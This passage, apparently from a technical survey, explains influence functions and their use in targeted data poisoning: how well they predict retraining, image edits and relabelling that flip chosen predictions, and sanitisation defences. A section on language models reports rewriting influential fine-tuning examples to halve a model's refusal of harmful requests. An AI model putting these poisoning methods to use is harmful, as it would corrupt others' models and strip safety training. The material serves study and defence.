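If H is only 0.01, the correct answer is 100, but after 100 steps the value is still about 64. Stopping early therefore understates the influence in the flattest directions, where a training point can move the model furthest. The random draws also add noise, so Koh and Liang averaged several runs. On MNIST, 10 runs of 5,000 steps each, or 50,000 draws from 55,000 training images, gave accurate estimates, and even a single run identified the most influential images.

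### The mean of five numbers

Removing a point is not an infinitesimal change, so an influence function only approximates its effect, as a very small data set shows. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4, which is the value of θ that minimises the average of ½(x − θ)². At θ = 4, the gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1. The influence function predicts that removing 10 will change the mean by −6/5 = −1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5.

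The number 4 equals the mean, so its gradient is zero and it has no influence. The predicted change from removing both 4 and 10 is therefore still −1.2, but the true change is −2, because the mean falls from 4 to 2 when only 1, 2 and 3 remain.

In both cases, the influence function uses the right gradient but divides it by the wrong curvature. It uses the curvature from all five numbers, when it should use the curvature from only those that remain. When k of n numbers are removed, the true change is the sum of (4 − x) over the removed numbers, divided by n − k, but the influence function divides by n. Its prediction is therefore too small by a fraction k/n, which is 20 percent for one number out of five and 40 percent for two. For one training image out of 55,000, the shortfall would be negligible.

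For added points, the influence function overestimates the effect instead. It predicts that a second 10 will raise the mean by 1.2, but the mean rises by only 1, because the new point also adds curvature. An attacker who adds points and relies on influence functions will therefore tend to overestimate their effect.

### The first tests

Koh and Liang compared predicted changes in test loss with the changes measured after retraining. For logistic regression on MNIST, they took a misclassified test image and the 500 training images with the most influence on it. They removed each training image separately and retrained the model each time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.

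Koh and Liang then tested influence functions on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. The loss of such a network is not convex, and training had not reached a minimum even after 500,000 steps, so the Hessian H had negative eigenvalues. They therefore damped it by replacing H with H + 0.01I. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. To measure the actual changes, they retrained from the already trained network for 30,000 steps, which is less demanding than training from scratch.

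The third test used a linear SVM on 1s and 7s. The plain formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing a point because the second derivative of the hinge loss is zero everywhere except at the kink, which leaves only the regulariser's curvature in H.

The plain formula fails on the toy SVM from the introduction. The clean points at x = 1 and x = −1 give w = 1, and adding an attack point at x = 0.5 with label −1 leaves w unchanged. Removing the attack point therefore has no effect on w, but the formula predicts that w will rise by 0.5. The formula omits the effect of the two clean points, which lie exactly on the kink in the hinge loss. Their dual variables change to offset the removal, which keeps w at 1. Mei and Zhu's SVM formula has the same fault because it treats the dual variables as constants.

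Koh and Liang repaired the estimate by replacing the hinge loss, for the influence calculation only, with

t log(1 + exp((1 − yf(x))/t))

As t goes to zero, this function approaches the hinge loss but curves more sharply near the kink. In the toy SVM with t = 0.001, each clean point adds 250 to the curvature, and the predicted change falls from 0.5 to 0.001. On the digits, the predicted changes had a correlation of 0.95 with those from retraining on the original hinge loss at the same t, and 0.91 at t = 0.1.

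Predictions can correlate highly with the true changes and still be the wrong size. If every prediction were half the true change, the correlation would still be 1. A high correlation is enough for ranking training points, but not for calculating how much damage a set of poison points will do.

### Removing groups of points

Poisoners usually add many points, and their combined effect may be large. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tried to make the approximation as inaccurate as they could. For each of five data sets, they built 1,700 groups that contained between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training points. Some groups shared a feature value or formed a cluster, and others consisted of the points with the most influence on one test prediction. They retrained a logistic regression model after removing each group.

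Ranking the groups by predicted effect gave nearly the same order as ranking them by actual effect, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. But the predicted sizes were often badly wrong and mostly too small, as with the mean. The predicted order was also fairly accurate for groups that arose naturally. In a data set of sentence pairs written by paid workers, the rank correlation for the effect of removing one worker's examples was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text.

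Koh and colleagues traced most of the error to the curvature. A Newton step uses the same push as the influence function but divides it by the curvature of the remaining data. For the five numbers it gives −6/4 = −1.5 and −6/3 = −2. Both are exact, as a Newton step is for any quadratic loss. It was also close to the actual effect on most of their data sets. But it needs a new Hessian for every group, whereas the influence of a group is the sum of its members' influences.

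The good ordering is not guaranteed, because Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the influence function and the Newton step gave effects of opposite sign. They also describe a simpler problem with clusters of similar points. Removing any one point hardly changes the model, because the others remain, but removing all of them does change it. Several near-copies of a poison point would form such a cluster.

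Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, proposed a correction that takes less computation. When a fraction p of the data is removed, they first divide the influence by 1 − p, which turns −1.2 into the correct −2 for the pair in the mean example. They then add a second-order term for groups whose curvature differs from the average. Their main theorem adds the two terms with the same sign, which is right for a group that gains weight. For removal, only the first term changes sign, as in the formula they later use to search for influential groups. With logistic regression on MNIST, the correction improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55 percent when half the data were removed, but only slightly for small random groups. On a neural network with two hidden layers, neither the original nor the corrected estimates correlated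 significantly with the results of retraining.

### Points that supply their own curvature

The error can be large even for a single point if the model has many parameters or the point is extreme. In the toy classifier with squared loss, adding the poison point at x = 3 with label −1 moved w from 2/3 to −1/12. The total curvature after the attack is 12, of which the poison point supplies 9. The influence function therefore predicts that removing the point will raise w by 2.25/12, or about 0.19, but the true rise is 0.75. An attacker who starts from the clean model overestimates the effect instead, predicting that the new point will lower w by 9/3 = 3, four times the real fall.

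Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct for this by dividing each point's influence by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage, the share of the curvature that it supplies in its own direction. For logistic regression

h = p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x

with H the Hessian of the summed loss. The toy poison point has a leverage of 9/12, so the corrected estimate is 0.1875/(1 − 0.75) = 0.75, which is exact. The correction takes little extra computation and still allows the influences of several points to be added up. It does not account for the way that removing one point changes the effect of removing another, so for the pair in the mean example it gives −1.5 instead of −2.

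Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on images, emails and sound recordings, removing between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training points. The ordinary influence function typically underestimated the effects of removal, while the rescaled version's estimates stayed close to the results of retraining. The difference between the two versions was largest when the number of features was close to or above the number of training points, as with 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish with 2,048 features each. Strong regularisation made the two versions agree. In a poisoning test, they added a mislabelled copy of a test image to a training set of cars and trucks, and the ordinary influence function underestimated how much the copy changed the model's output for the test image.

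A second paper by the same two researchers, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), explains how these errors grow. Earlier proofs assumed that the loss curves strongly everywhere, and their error bounds were far too pessimistic. Rubinstein and Hopkins need strong curvature only near the Newton step. For logistic regression with d normally distributed features, n training points and k random removals, where k and d are well below √n, they proved that the average errors in the parameters have these sizes, up to logarithmic factors:

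- The Newton step misses the retrained model by kd/n².
- The influence function misses the Newton step by (k^(3/2)d^(1/2) + k^(1/2)d^(3/2))/n².

Removing k random points in this setting moves the parameters by about √(kd)/n, so the relative error of the influence function is roughly (k + d)/n. The k/n term is the shortfall in the mean example, and d/n is the average leverage of a point. With 100 features and 100,000 points, the relative error for one removal is on the order of 0.1%.

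Poison points are not a random sample, however. For the worst possible choice of k points, both errors also include a term of size k²/n², and the Newton step has no proven advantage once k exceeds d.

### Deep networks

For a long time, Koh and Liang's small network was one of the few deep models on which influence functions had worked. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how far that success extends. They first trained a tiny network on measurements of iris flowers, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making it deeper also lowered it.

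For larger networks, the 40 training images with the most influence on a test image were removed one at a time, and training was continued from the existing parameters after each removal. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss. "Hardest" is the test image with the highest loss, and "middling" is one with a median loss.

| Network | MNIST, hardest | MNIST, middling | MNIST, hardest, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, hardest | CIFAR-10, hardest, no weight decay |
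|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.41 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The small network, which Koh and Liang used, is the only one with good results for both MNIST test images. The rest of the table is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. On CIFAR-10, three of the five networks did better without weight decay, and several correlations were above 0.6. Each column uses a single test image, and in a separate experiment the small network's rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images.

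On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But Basu and colleagues found that retraining was itself an unreliable standard. When they trained the network for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing one training image. Because the cause of the fragility was still unclear, *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the experiments and the measures used to validate the estimates.

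### A different question from retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered an explanation. They split the difference between an influence estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts:

1. Retraining starts from the original random parameters, while the influence function describes a small move from the trained ones. In a non-convex problem, these can lead to different minima.
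2. Damping keeps the estimate close to the trained parameters.
3. Training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of further training.
4. The influence function replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. The method for multiplying by the inverse Hessian is only approximate.

In their experiments, which included image classifiers and small language models, the first three parts accounted for most of the difference. Bae and colleagues regard only the last two as errors. The first three arise because the influence function answers a different question, which they define through the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With θˢ for the trained parameters, possibly short of a minimum, and f for the network's output, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

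(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training data. For squared loss, Dᵢ is half the squared difference between the new prediction and the old one. The second term rewards a higher loss on the removed example z, and the third keeps the parameters near their present values. The resulting network fits z less well but otherwise behaves as before.

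They removed random training images from MNIST networks, 20 per network, and compared influence estimates of the change in test loss with three standards.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

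Each correlation is rough because it rests on only 20 removals, but the last column clearly differs from the others. The rank correlations with the PBRF varied more, at 0.52 for LeNet and 0.76 to 0.99 for the others. The linear approximation also became much less accurate as Bae and colleagues removed more of the data, so their reply does not support influence estimates for large groups.

They argue that the PBRF can replace retraining for finding influential or mislabelled examples and for crafting poisoning attacks. The case is stronger for finding examples than for poisoning. Someone inspecting a finished network wants to know which examples it depends on now, but a poisoner whose victim trains a new network from scratch needs to know what that training will produce. The influence estimates did not predict this in the experiment. However, random images have very little effect on a network,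 so the experiment does not show how well influence functions predict the effect of strong, deliberately chosen poison.

### Language models

The PBRF has since become the usual justification for applying influence functions to large networks. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) adopted it in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They also replaced the Hessian with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Even this matrix is far too large to store, so they approximated it layer by layer with EK-FAC. K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, represents each layer's block by two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries and the two small matrices have a million each.

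In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on most of the tasks they tried. They attributed this to errors in the inverse-Hessian calculation and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning. Most fundamentally, they argued that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. The PBRF was still in use in late 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, describes the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid its unrealistic assumptions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), an experimental study of how language models learn grammar, treats influence scores as approximations to the PBRF.

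Retraining a large language model without one sentence would take too much computation and would probably change nothing measurable. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) therefore removed every training sentence with a particular property. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), once with those sentences and once without. They kept only the test cases that the model trained with the sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, then checked whether the influence scores pointed to the removed sentences.

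One property was the use of quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". With the best method, up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had this property. The figure was at most 51 percent for two other grammatical patterns, 30 percent for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", and 35 percent for facts, such as which city is the capital of a country. K-FAC did best on grammar, and TrackStar, which uses a different approximation to the curvature, did best on facts. Ignoring the curvature gave the worst results.

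BM25, a standard keyword search formula that uses no model, found sentences with reflexive pronouns 100 percent of the time. It did about as well as the best influence method on one other grammatical pattern and worse on the rest. In this test, BM25 also did worse on facts, partly because the ranking compared a correct statement with an incorrect one. If the two statements differ only in the country named, a keyword search looks for the country and ignores the city. BM25 did much better when the ranking used only the correct statement. Earlier work by Chang and co-authors found BM25 better than TrackStar at retrieving sentences that state a fact.

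A retrieved sentence that lacks the property may still be a correct retrieval. Many sentences retrieved for grammar contained related patterns, such as "The boy hurt his knee" for "The boy hurt himself". For facts in the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19 percent mentioned both. Mentions of a single name may have shaped the model's answers. Removing the sentences that supported known facts lowered accuracy on those facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points, so the model must have learned many answers from other text.

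Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, although influence scores can vary between training runs. They tested whether highly ranked sentences are relevant, but not whether removing them would change the model by the predicted amount. Newer methods that differentiate the training run itself, as Tang and colleagues did for recommenders, may match retraining more closely. Sindlinger and colleagues left these methods out because they are hard to scale to many test cases.

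## How can influence functions be used to flip a chosen prediction?

An attacker who wants to flip one prediction needs to know how the loss on that test point changes when a training input moves. Koh and Liang derive this from the formula for reweighting. Suppose the attacker replaces a training example z, with input x, by a copy z′ with the same label and the input x + δ. This amounts to moving z's weight onto z′. As a weight of ε moves across, the parameters change at the rate

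dθ/dε = −H⁻¹[∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)]

and the replacement is complete at ε = 1/n. When δ is small, the bracket is approximately Jδ, where the matrix J holds the derivatives of ∇L(z, θ̂) with respect to x. The loss on the test point therefore changes by about

−(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ J δ

For an image, the factor in front of δ contains one number per pixel value. Where that number is positive, brightening the pixel raises the test loss.

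### The same gradient as in the KKT attacks

Mei and Zhu's implicit gradient is ∂θ/∂D = −H⁻¹ ∂G/∂D, where G is the gradient of the training objective. If that objective is the average loss, the only part of G that contains x is ∇L(z, θ)/n. So ∂G/∂x = J/n, and

∂θ/∂x = −(1/n) H⁻¹ J

Multiplying this by ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ gives the influence formula again.

The 2012 attack on SVMs has the same form but uses the hinge loss on a validation set instead of the loss on one test point. It replaces H with the KKT equations for the margin support vectors, and smoothing the hinge loss gives the same result in the limit.

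Koh and Liang state this equivalence for continuous data and extend it to the 2016 attack on recommenders. It holds for the exact gradients, but not for the shortcut in the recommender attack or for the SVM derivative that Mei and Zhu printed.

Unlike the KKT derivation, the influence formula also covers discrete changes such as new labels, because it uses the difference of two gradients, which does not require δ to be small. Koh and Liang suggest using the size of the gradient to measure how vulnerable a model is to altered training data. This measure is local, since it gives the rate at which the test loss begins to rise but not how much an attacker can raise it.

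### Altering photographs of dogs and fish

Koh and Liang used the gradient to alter training photographs so slightly that a person could not see the difference. In each round, the attack moves every pixel value of a training image x by the same small amount α, up or down according to the sign of the gradient g:

x ← Π[x + α sign(g)]

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255. The projection Π allows only changes too small to alter that number, and pulls back any value that has moved further. The attacker then retrains the model and computes a new gradient, for 100 rounds. Retraining corrects the first-order estimate as the attack proceeds.

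The same limit makes the attack harder to carry out. Saving the altered image as an 8-bit file would round it back to the original, so the attacker has to get pixel values with more than 8-bit precision into the training data.

The model was trained to distinguish dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly, and Koh and Liang tried to flip each of those 591 predictions separately. They succeeded for 57 percent of the predictions by altering one of the 1,800 training images, for 77 percent by altering two, and for all but one prediction by altering ten.

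Each attack used its own version of the training set, so the 57 percent does not mean that one altered photograph ruined the classifier. Koh and Liang also attacked 30 photographs of one author's dog together, and changing a single training image flipped the predictions for 16 of them.

### What the frozen layers contribute

Koh and Liang used Inception v3, a deep image classifier, and froze all its pretrained layers except the top one. The frozen layers turn each photograph into a list of 2,048 features, so training the top layer is the same as logistic regression on those features. This makes the training problem convex, and influence functions work best on convex problems.

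The frozen layers also amplify the attack. The altered images moved by less than 1 percent of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about the full average distance when measured in features. The 2012 attack targeted an SVM that took raw pixels as input. Without this amplification, it needed changes that anyone could see. Koh and Liang point out that a defender who examines the features might detect their attack.

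When there are more features than training images, the training data also hardly vary in many directions. Koh and Liang observed that the attack moves an image along these directions, where the model overfits to it. They expect larger training sets to be harder to attack.

They describe the result as the first proof of concept for visually indistinguishable training attacks on highly accurate neural networks. The finished classifier fits that description, but the learner under attack was logistic regression. If the victim retrained every layer, the features would change during training, and the attacker could no longer count on the same amplification.

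Ambiguous or mislabelled training images were the most effective to alter. One photograph showed both a dog and a fish, and the model gave its label a probability of only 77 percent. The next lowest was 90 percent. The factor 1 − p in the logistic regression derivative, where p is the probability of the label, is therefore 0.23 for the ambiguous photograph and at most 0.10 for any other.

### The fewest points to remove or relabel

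Two later papers applied influence functions to discrete changes. Their main purpose was to help people contest automated decisions, but an attacker who can edit a training set could use the same calculation.

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, estimate how much removing each training point would change the predicted probability for one test point. They add up the largest changes until the total is enough to flip the prediction. A second version updates the model as if those points were gone, then looks for a smaller set among them. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, make the same kind of estimate for changing labels. Both methods are greedy and may miss a smaller set. Gupta and colleagues' proof that a related labelling problem is NP-complete suggests that no fast method will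 always find the smallest set.

Both papers used regularised logistic regression. The table shows the percentage of test points for which each method found a set, and the percentage whose prediction flipped after retraining. The text classifiers used word counts. The removal figures come from the second version of the method.

| Data | Training points | Removal: found | Removal: flipped | Relabelling: found | Relabelling: flipped |
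|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 78 | 78 | 100 | 72 |
| Essays (top grade or not) | 11,678 | 12 | 11 | 77 | 40 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 67 | 60 | 99 | 87 |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 99 | 91 | 100 | 75 |
| Emotions | 9,025 | 91 | 91 | – | – |
| Loans | 21,120 | – | – | 61 | 49 |

Relabelling a training example is a stronger change than removing it because relabelling reverses the example's pull on the model, while removal only eliminates it. In logistic regression, if the model gives an example's original label probability p, the example pulls the model towards that label with strength 1 − p. Relabelling replaces this with a pull of strength p in the opposite direction, so the total change is always 1. If p is 0.9, removing the example changes the pull by only 0.1.

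Flipping a prediction took fewer label changes than removals on average. Yang, Xu and Yu needed 67 changed labels on the loan data, against 440 removals, and 49 on hate speech, against 412. On movie reviews they report 139 against 637, but the size of that advantage is uncertain, because Yang, Jain and Wallace had found sets averaging 151 removals on the same data. Yang, Xu and Yu write in their abstract that changing fewer than 2 percent of the labels can always flip a prediction. Their results do not support "always", since half of the loan predictions and more than half of the essay grades did not flip.

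Relabelling also failed more often after the method had found a set. Both methods stop as soon as the estimate crosses the threshold, so a small error can leave the prediction unchanged. Influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing a group, which gives removal a safety margin. Relabelling has less of this margin, probably because relabelled points stay in the training set and keep their curvature.

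In one case, the model classified a favourable film review that mentioned sex, drugs and show tunes as negative. Removing a single hostile review that also mentioned sex and drugs from the training data would have reversed the prediction. Yang, Jain and Wallace suggest that the writer of a misjudged text could cite such a finding in an appeal. Yang, Xu and Yu acknowledge the opposite use, in which someone deliberately mislabels data to overturn a correct decision.

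Neither a model's confidence nor its accuracy reliably shows how fragile a prediction is. Both papers found confident predictions that a few changes to the training data would flip. When Yang, Xu and Yu mislabelled up to 30 percent of the training points, accuracy hardly fell, but flipping a prediction took clearly fewer further label changes.

### Some targets are much harder than others

Studies of targeted attacks usually report an average success rate over randomly chosen test points, as Koh and Liang did. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, show that such an average can hide how much success varies from one target to another. They tested gradient matching, an attack that alters training images so that learning from them also pushes the network towards the wrong answer on the target. The attacker could slightly alter 1 percent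 of the CIFAR-10 training images but not their labels, and the victim trained a ResNet-18 network from scratch.

The attack was tested on 100 images of planes, with each of the nine wrong classes as a target, and succeeded 79 percent of the time on average. It succeeded in all eight trials for 59 percent of the image and target pairs, but in less than 40 percent of trials for 17 percent of them.

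Xu and colleagues predict how hard a target image is to attack without running an attack. They train networks on clean data from 100 random starting points and record how often the networks classify the image correctly over all 40 passes through the data. The attack succeeded 47 percent of the time on the 50 plane images that were classified correctly most often, and 94 percent of the time on the 50 that were classified correctly least often.

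Some low-scoring images need little or no attacking, because clean networks often misclassify them. In 1,135 of 9,000 pairs, the clean model already predicted the attacker's class, and Xu and colleagues excluded these pairs from a later analysis. A second experiment avoids most of this problem by including only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. Like Koh and Liang's experiment, it used a frozen network with a trainable top layer. An attack called Bullseye Polytope still succeeded on 95 percent of the low-scoring images and 50 percent of the high-scoring ones. With an older attack, feature collision, the rates were 28 and 1 percent.

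The score helps predict whether an attack will succeed in cases where the finished model's confidence does not. Among plane images that the attacker wanted classified as birds, attacks succeeded 91 percent of the time on a group with slightly lower scores and 47 percent of the time on the highest-scoring group, although the final models classified both with almost complete confidence. Raising the attacker's budget from 1 to 5 percent of the training data increased success on ten hard images only from 64 to 73 percent, while 0.1 percent was enough for a 70 percent success rate on ten easy ones.

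The score works less well away from the extremes. On 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for gradient matching, but −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and 500 training images for each, images rated hard to attack were sometimes easier than those rated easy. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 66 percent of attempts against the hard-rated images and 25 percent against the easy-rated ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, which makes predictions during training too erratic to be informative.

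They also compare different wrong classes for the same image by measuring how large a single gradient step on the model's parameters must be to make it predict the attacker's class. For eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the required step was larger on average for the hardest wrong class to induce than for the easiest.

### Editing training data for larger models

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes influence-based poisoning as highly effective in convex models but an open challenge in deep networks. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) extended Koh and Liang's attack to networks in which every layer is trained, using the curvature approximation that Grosse and colleagues had applied to language models.

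In their main experiment, Rosser and colleagues edited 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images to make a small network assign a chosen class to one test image. The probability of that class rose in all 2,000 trials, and the share of trials in which it was the network's top prediction rose from 10 to 37 percent. The share started at 10 percent because they tried all ten classes for every image, so the network already predicted the chosen class in one trial out of ten. In the other 1,800 trials, the prediction changed to the chosen class 547 times, or 30 percent of the time.

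Even this result depends on a short retraining run, in which Rosser and colleagues restarted training near the end and continued for one pass through the data. The effect generally shrank as they retrained for longer, up to a full run from scratch. This fits Bae and colleagues' finding that influence estimates describe small changes to a trained network better than they describe retraining. Edits made for one architecture had only weak and inconsistent effects on another. Inserting 100 mislabelled copies of the test image generally worked better than the subtle edits, though it would be much easier to notice.

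The method did worse on language. Rosser and colleagues edited 100 stories in the training data of an 8-million-parameter model to make it favour one animal's name where another belonged. The probabilities usually moved in the intended direction, but the chosen animal became more likely than the correct one at only about 0.1 percent of positions. They conclude there is no good evidence that current versions of the attack would survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning.

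Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, had more success with fine-tuning, where the training examples are instructions paired with answers. They used influence functions to select 2.5 percent of the examples for four open-weight language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting these examples, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects on how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Rewriting the answers could make the models decline more or less often, and had a larger effect than rewriting randomly chosen examples. Removing and relabelling points in logistic regression differ in a similar way, though Luo and colleagues stress that the influence formula does not predict the effect of rewriting, and they use it only to choose the examples.

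They found a similar pattern when they tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model refuses harmful requests. Its score on HarmBench, a standard test of this, was 0.84 after ordinary fine-tuning and stayed between 0.82 and 0.86 when they deleted or upweighted influential examples. Rewriting the examples that most supported refusal, so that they taught the opposite, lowered the score to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for rewriting random examples. On another test of harmful requests, the two kinds of rewriting lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.33 and 0.35, so choosing examples by influence added little.

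## Can a defender remove the poison or limit its effect?

The most common defence against poisoning is data sanitisation, which means removing suspicious points before training. Most filters remove outliers, because an attacker who can add only a few points needs each one to have a large effect on the model, and the points with the largest effect usually lie far from the clean data.

### Filtering by distance to the class centres

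A defender who knows the centre of each class, the average of its clean points, can use a sphere filter or a slab filter. The sphere filter discards every point more than a set distance from the centre of its labelled class. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two centres, the direction in which a misplaced point most disrupts a linear classifier.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, combined the two filters and asked how much damage any attack that passes them could do. Let n be the number of clean points, εn the number of poison points and F the region that the filters allow. The attacker picks poison from F to make the training loss as high as possible, and the learner then picks the parameters θ that make it as low as possible. Reversing the order, so that the attacker chooses after seeing θ, can only help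 the attacker. Whichever θ one tries, the final training loss (divided by n) is therefore at most

U(θ) = (1/n) × (total loss on the clean points) + ε × (highest loss on any point in F)

An attacker who has seen θ puts all the poison at the single worst point in F, so the defender can compute U without searching over combinations of points. If the loss is convex, U is convex in θ whatever the shape of F, so the defender can look for the θ that gives the lowest bound.

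Steinhardt and colleagues minimise U in rounds. Each round finds the allowed point on which the current model has the highest loss, then moves θ a little to lower U. After εn rounds, the lowest U is an upper bound on the training loss, and the points found form an actual attack. The gap between this bound and the loss under the attack is at most the average regret, which shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The 2020 model-targeted attack by Suya and co-authors has a similar proof.

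In the toy SVM without its regulariser, the class centres are at 1 and −1, and the attacker adds one point. If the sphere filter has a radius of ½, a point labelled −1 has to lie between −1.5 and −0.5. The model w = 2 then has no loss on any clean or allowed point, so the bound is zero. With a radius of 2, the attacker can put a point labelled −1 at x = 1, and the lowest bound on the total loss is 2. The bound overstates the damage when the model does not fit the poison. Here the attack produces a total loss of 2, but all of it falls on the poison point, and the model still classifies both clean points correctly.

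The argument applies to new data only if the sample is large enough that training loss is close to test loss. It also assumes that the loss is convex, that the filter removes no clean points that matter, and that the attacker cannot influence F. The defender can guarantee the last condition by setting the filter from clean data, which a deployed system may not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend the method for assessing defences at the design stage.

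They trained linear SVMs on handwritten 1s and 7s, on the photographs of dogs and fish that Koh and Liang had used, and on IMDB film reviews. The table gives test error. The last column is for a filter that computes its centres from the poisoned data.

| Data | Poison | Clean error | Worst attack, fixed filter | Upper bound, fixed filter | Worst attack, poisoned centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
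| MNIST 1 and 7 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogs and fish | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 10% | 22% |
| IMDB reviews | 3% | 12% | 23% | – | – |

With a fixed filter, the image sets withstood ten times the amount of poison that nearly doubled the error on the IMDB reviews. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. Each extra word enlarges the region in which the attacker can place poison, but hardly moves the two classes apart.

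A gradient attack like those of 2012 and 2015 did worse than the new attack on the image data and seemed to get stuck in local optima. Steinhardt and colleagues add in a footnote that Mei and Zhu, who had published a claim of convexity, told them it was incorrect.

The last column shows how much the defence depends on knowing the true centres. Poison that passes the filter moves the centre of its class, which turns the line along which the slab filter measures distance. The attacker can then place points far outside the region that clean data would have allowed. The early anomaly detectors that retrained on whatever they accepted had the same weakness. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image sets at up to 5 percent poison.

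The upper bound doesn't include any accuracy lost when the filter removes clean data, because it is calculated as if the learner keeps all of that data. In their illustrations, Steinhardt and colleagues set each limit at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so a real filter with these settings would discard at least 30 percent of the clean points.

### Attacks built to pass the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) then designed attacks against a wider range of filters. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* tests five, including the sphere and slab filters. The other three each discard one kind of point: those with a high loss under a model trained on all the data, those far from their nearest neighbours, and those poorly described by the few directions in which the data vary most.

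The attacks add many copies of very few distinct points. Each copy has neighbours at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbour filter keeps it. A large enough cluster of copies also creates one of the main directions of variation in the data.

The loss filter can fail even against a single poison point. In the toy classifier with squared loss, the poison point at x = 3 moved w to −1/12. The model's loss is then 0.28 on the poison point and 0.59 on each clean point, so discarding the points with the highest loss would remove the clean ones.

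The three attacks differ in how they handle the bilevel problem. The influence attack follows the implicit gradient, as earlier attacks did, but moves the poison back into the allowed region after every step. The KKT attack picks a decoy model with a high test error, then looks for allowed points that satisfy the learner's optimality conditions at that model. Since the decoy stays fixed, the attacker does not have to retrain after each change. The minimax attack extends the 2017 method by also requiring the poison to have a low loss under a decoy model, which helps the poison pass the loss filter.

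With 3 percent poison, the attacks raised test error from 3 to 24 percent on Enron, a collection of emails labelled as spam or legitimate, and from 12 to 29 percent on IMDB. The two image sets were again less vulnerable. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang conclude that simple sanitisation fails and that defences need testing against attackers who know about them. The attacks are white-box, so the figures apply to a well-informed attacker.

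### Why some data resist

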